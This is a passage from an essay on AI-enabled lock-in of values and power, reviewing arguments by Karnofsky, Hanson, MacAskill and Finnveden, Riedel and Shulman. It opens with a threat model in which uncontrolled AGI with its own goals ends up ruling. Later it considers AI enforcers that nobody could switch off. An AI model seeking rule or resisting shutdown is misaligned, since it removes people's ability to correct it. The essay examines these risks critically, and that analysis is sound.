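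Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people deployed AGI widely without learning to control it, AI systems with their own goals would probably end up ruling. Failure to control AGI would therefore not necessarily bring back ordinary politics.

### Karnofsky, Hanson and the problem of rivals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. He then named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in this argument. *Weak point in "most important century"* lists what has stopped rulers from keeping things as they were: death, the replacement of one generation by the next, limited control over what people do, natural events, and governments that wanted to improve things. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken all of these. His extreme example is a society of "digital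 people", minds that run on computers, in an environment that resets whenever something important changes.

Competition between societies might still keep the world changing, because better technology would help attackers as well as defenders. Hanson had raised this objection on his blog, and Karnofsky accepted the possibility but saw three ways competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates research could turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The great powers could agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them.

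Even continued competition might lead to a predictable future. If the most ambitious and aggressive beings always won, they would eventually fill the galaxy and do little except fight for resources. This future would be about as hard to escape as one a ruler had imposed. Karnofsky contrasts it with a future that stays truly open, perhaps because people took steps to protect diversity. He is "far from confident" about all of this, and thinks most of his larger argument would hold without lock-in.

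In his reply to MacAskill's book, Hanson accuses him of confusing two processes: one power with fixed values taking over the world, and competition gradually selecting the values that spread best. Hanson thinks a takeover would require a single AI system to get far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would not help people living before then.

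Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeover is more serious. The leading AI companies have so far been only months apart, and nobody has shown that a lead of that size would let one of them dominate the world. But a government could lock in its rule over its own country without conquering anyone, provided it could defend itself. Nuclear weapons already make invasion very dangerous, as North Korea's survival suggests. Hanson's objection therefore applies much more strongly to a world government than to a regime or company that controls one well-armed country.

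Other critics question the history behind the idea. In his book, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes before it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious to claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity". MacAskill's comparison with a roulette ball has the same weakness, because a ball settles when friction slows it, and he has to show that something similar acts on history. The technologies he suggests might do that, but the comparison is not evidence that they will.

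### Rulers who choose to give up power

Rulers sometimes give up power when they could have kept it, as King Juan Carlos did in Spain. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might do the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution they could not change if they later changed their minds.

But one generous ruler is not enough if other rulers succeed him. Karnofsky points out that a society opposed to lock-in gets repeated chances to change its mind, while a society that favours lock-in may need only a few years to bring it about. If an open society has a 1 per cent chance of falling into permanent dictatorship each decade, the survival formula gives it a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. An open society can also reduce its risk over time, though, so it too could reach escape velocity.

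A ruler who built MacAskill's constitution would have to decide whether to keep a way of overriding it. Without one, he couldn't correct his mistakes, but anyone who stole it or forced him to use it could also change course. He might also regard giving up control as irresponsible. MacAskill imagines such a ruler asking whether he should risk letting fascists take over after him, and a fascist ruler could ask the same question about democrats.

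### Rights that nobody can repeal

Some countries have already tried to make parts of their law permanent. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles, including human dignity and democracy. The people who wrote it had seen what happened to the previous constitution under Hitler. The American Constitution used the same device to protect the slave trade. Before 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves.

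Both rules limited what later majorities could do, so they differ partly in their content. But content is a poor guide for anyone writing a permanent rule, since slaveholders thought their rule was reasonable too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by a researcher on lock-in, drew the objection that concentrated power is not always bad. The researcher agreed, but had not worked out what a good kind would look like and was focusing on preventing the worst.

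A better test is whether people living under a rule can still discover that it is wrong and correct it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest institutions that resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection. A permanent right to criticise the government passes the test because it helps people find mistakes in everything else, but a permanent rule that a particular party must govern fails. An AI-enforced company charter that protected shareholders for ever would also fail, because the people the company governed could not vote on it.

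MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop someone from making everything permanent. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself become the permanent ruler. He is right that MacAskill's solution needs an enforcer, and a good rule doesn't guarantee that the enforcer will be trustworthy. If an AI system that nobody could switch off enforced free speech, people would have to rely on it always interpreting free speech correctly.

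Germany's permanent clause is less dangerous than one enforced by AI because people enforce it and other people can replace them. The judges of its Constitutional Court serve for twelve years, and elected legislators choose their successors. The German people can also replace the constitution itself by freely adopting another. This makes the protection weaker, since a determined movement could capture the court over time, which an AI enforcer would prevent. But it also means the clause has lasted because each generation of Germans has been willing to keep it.
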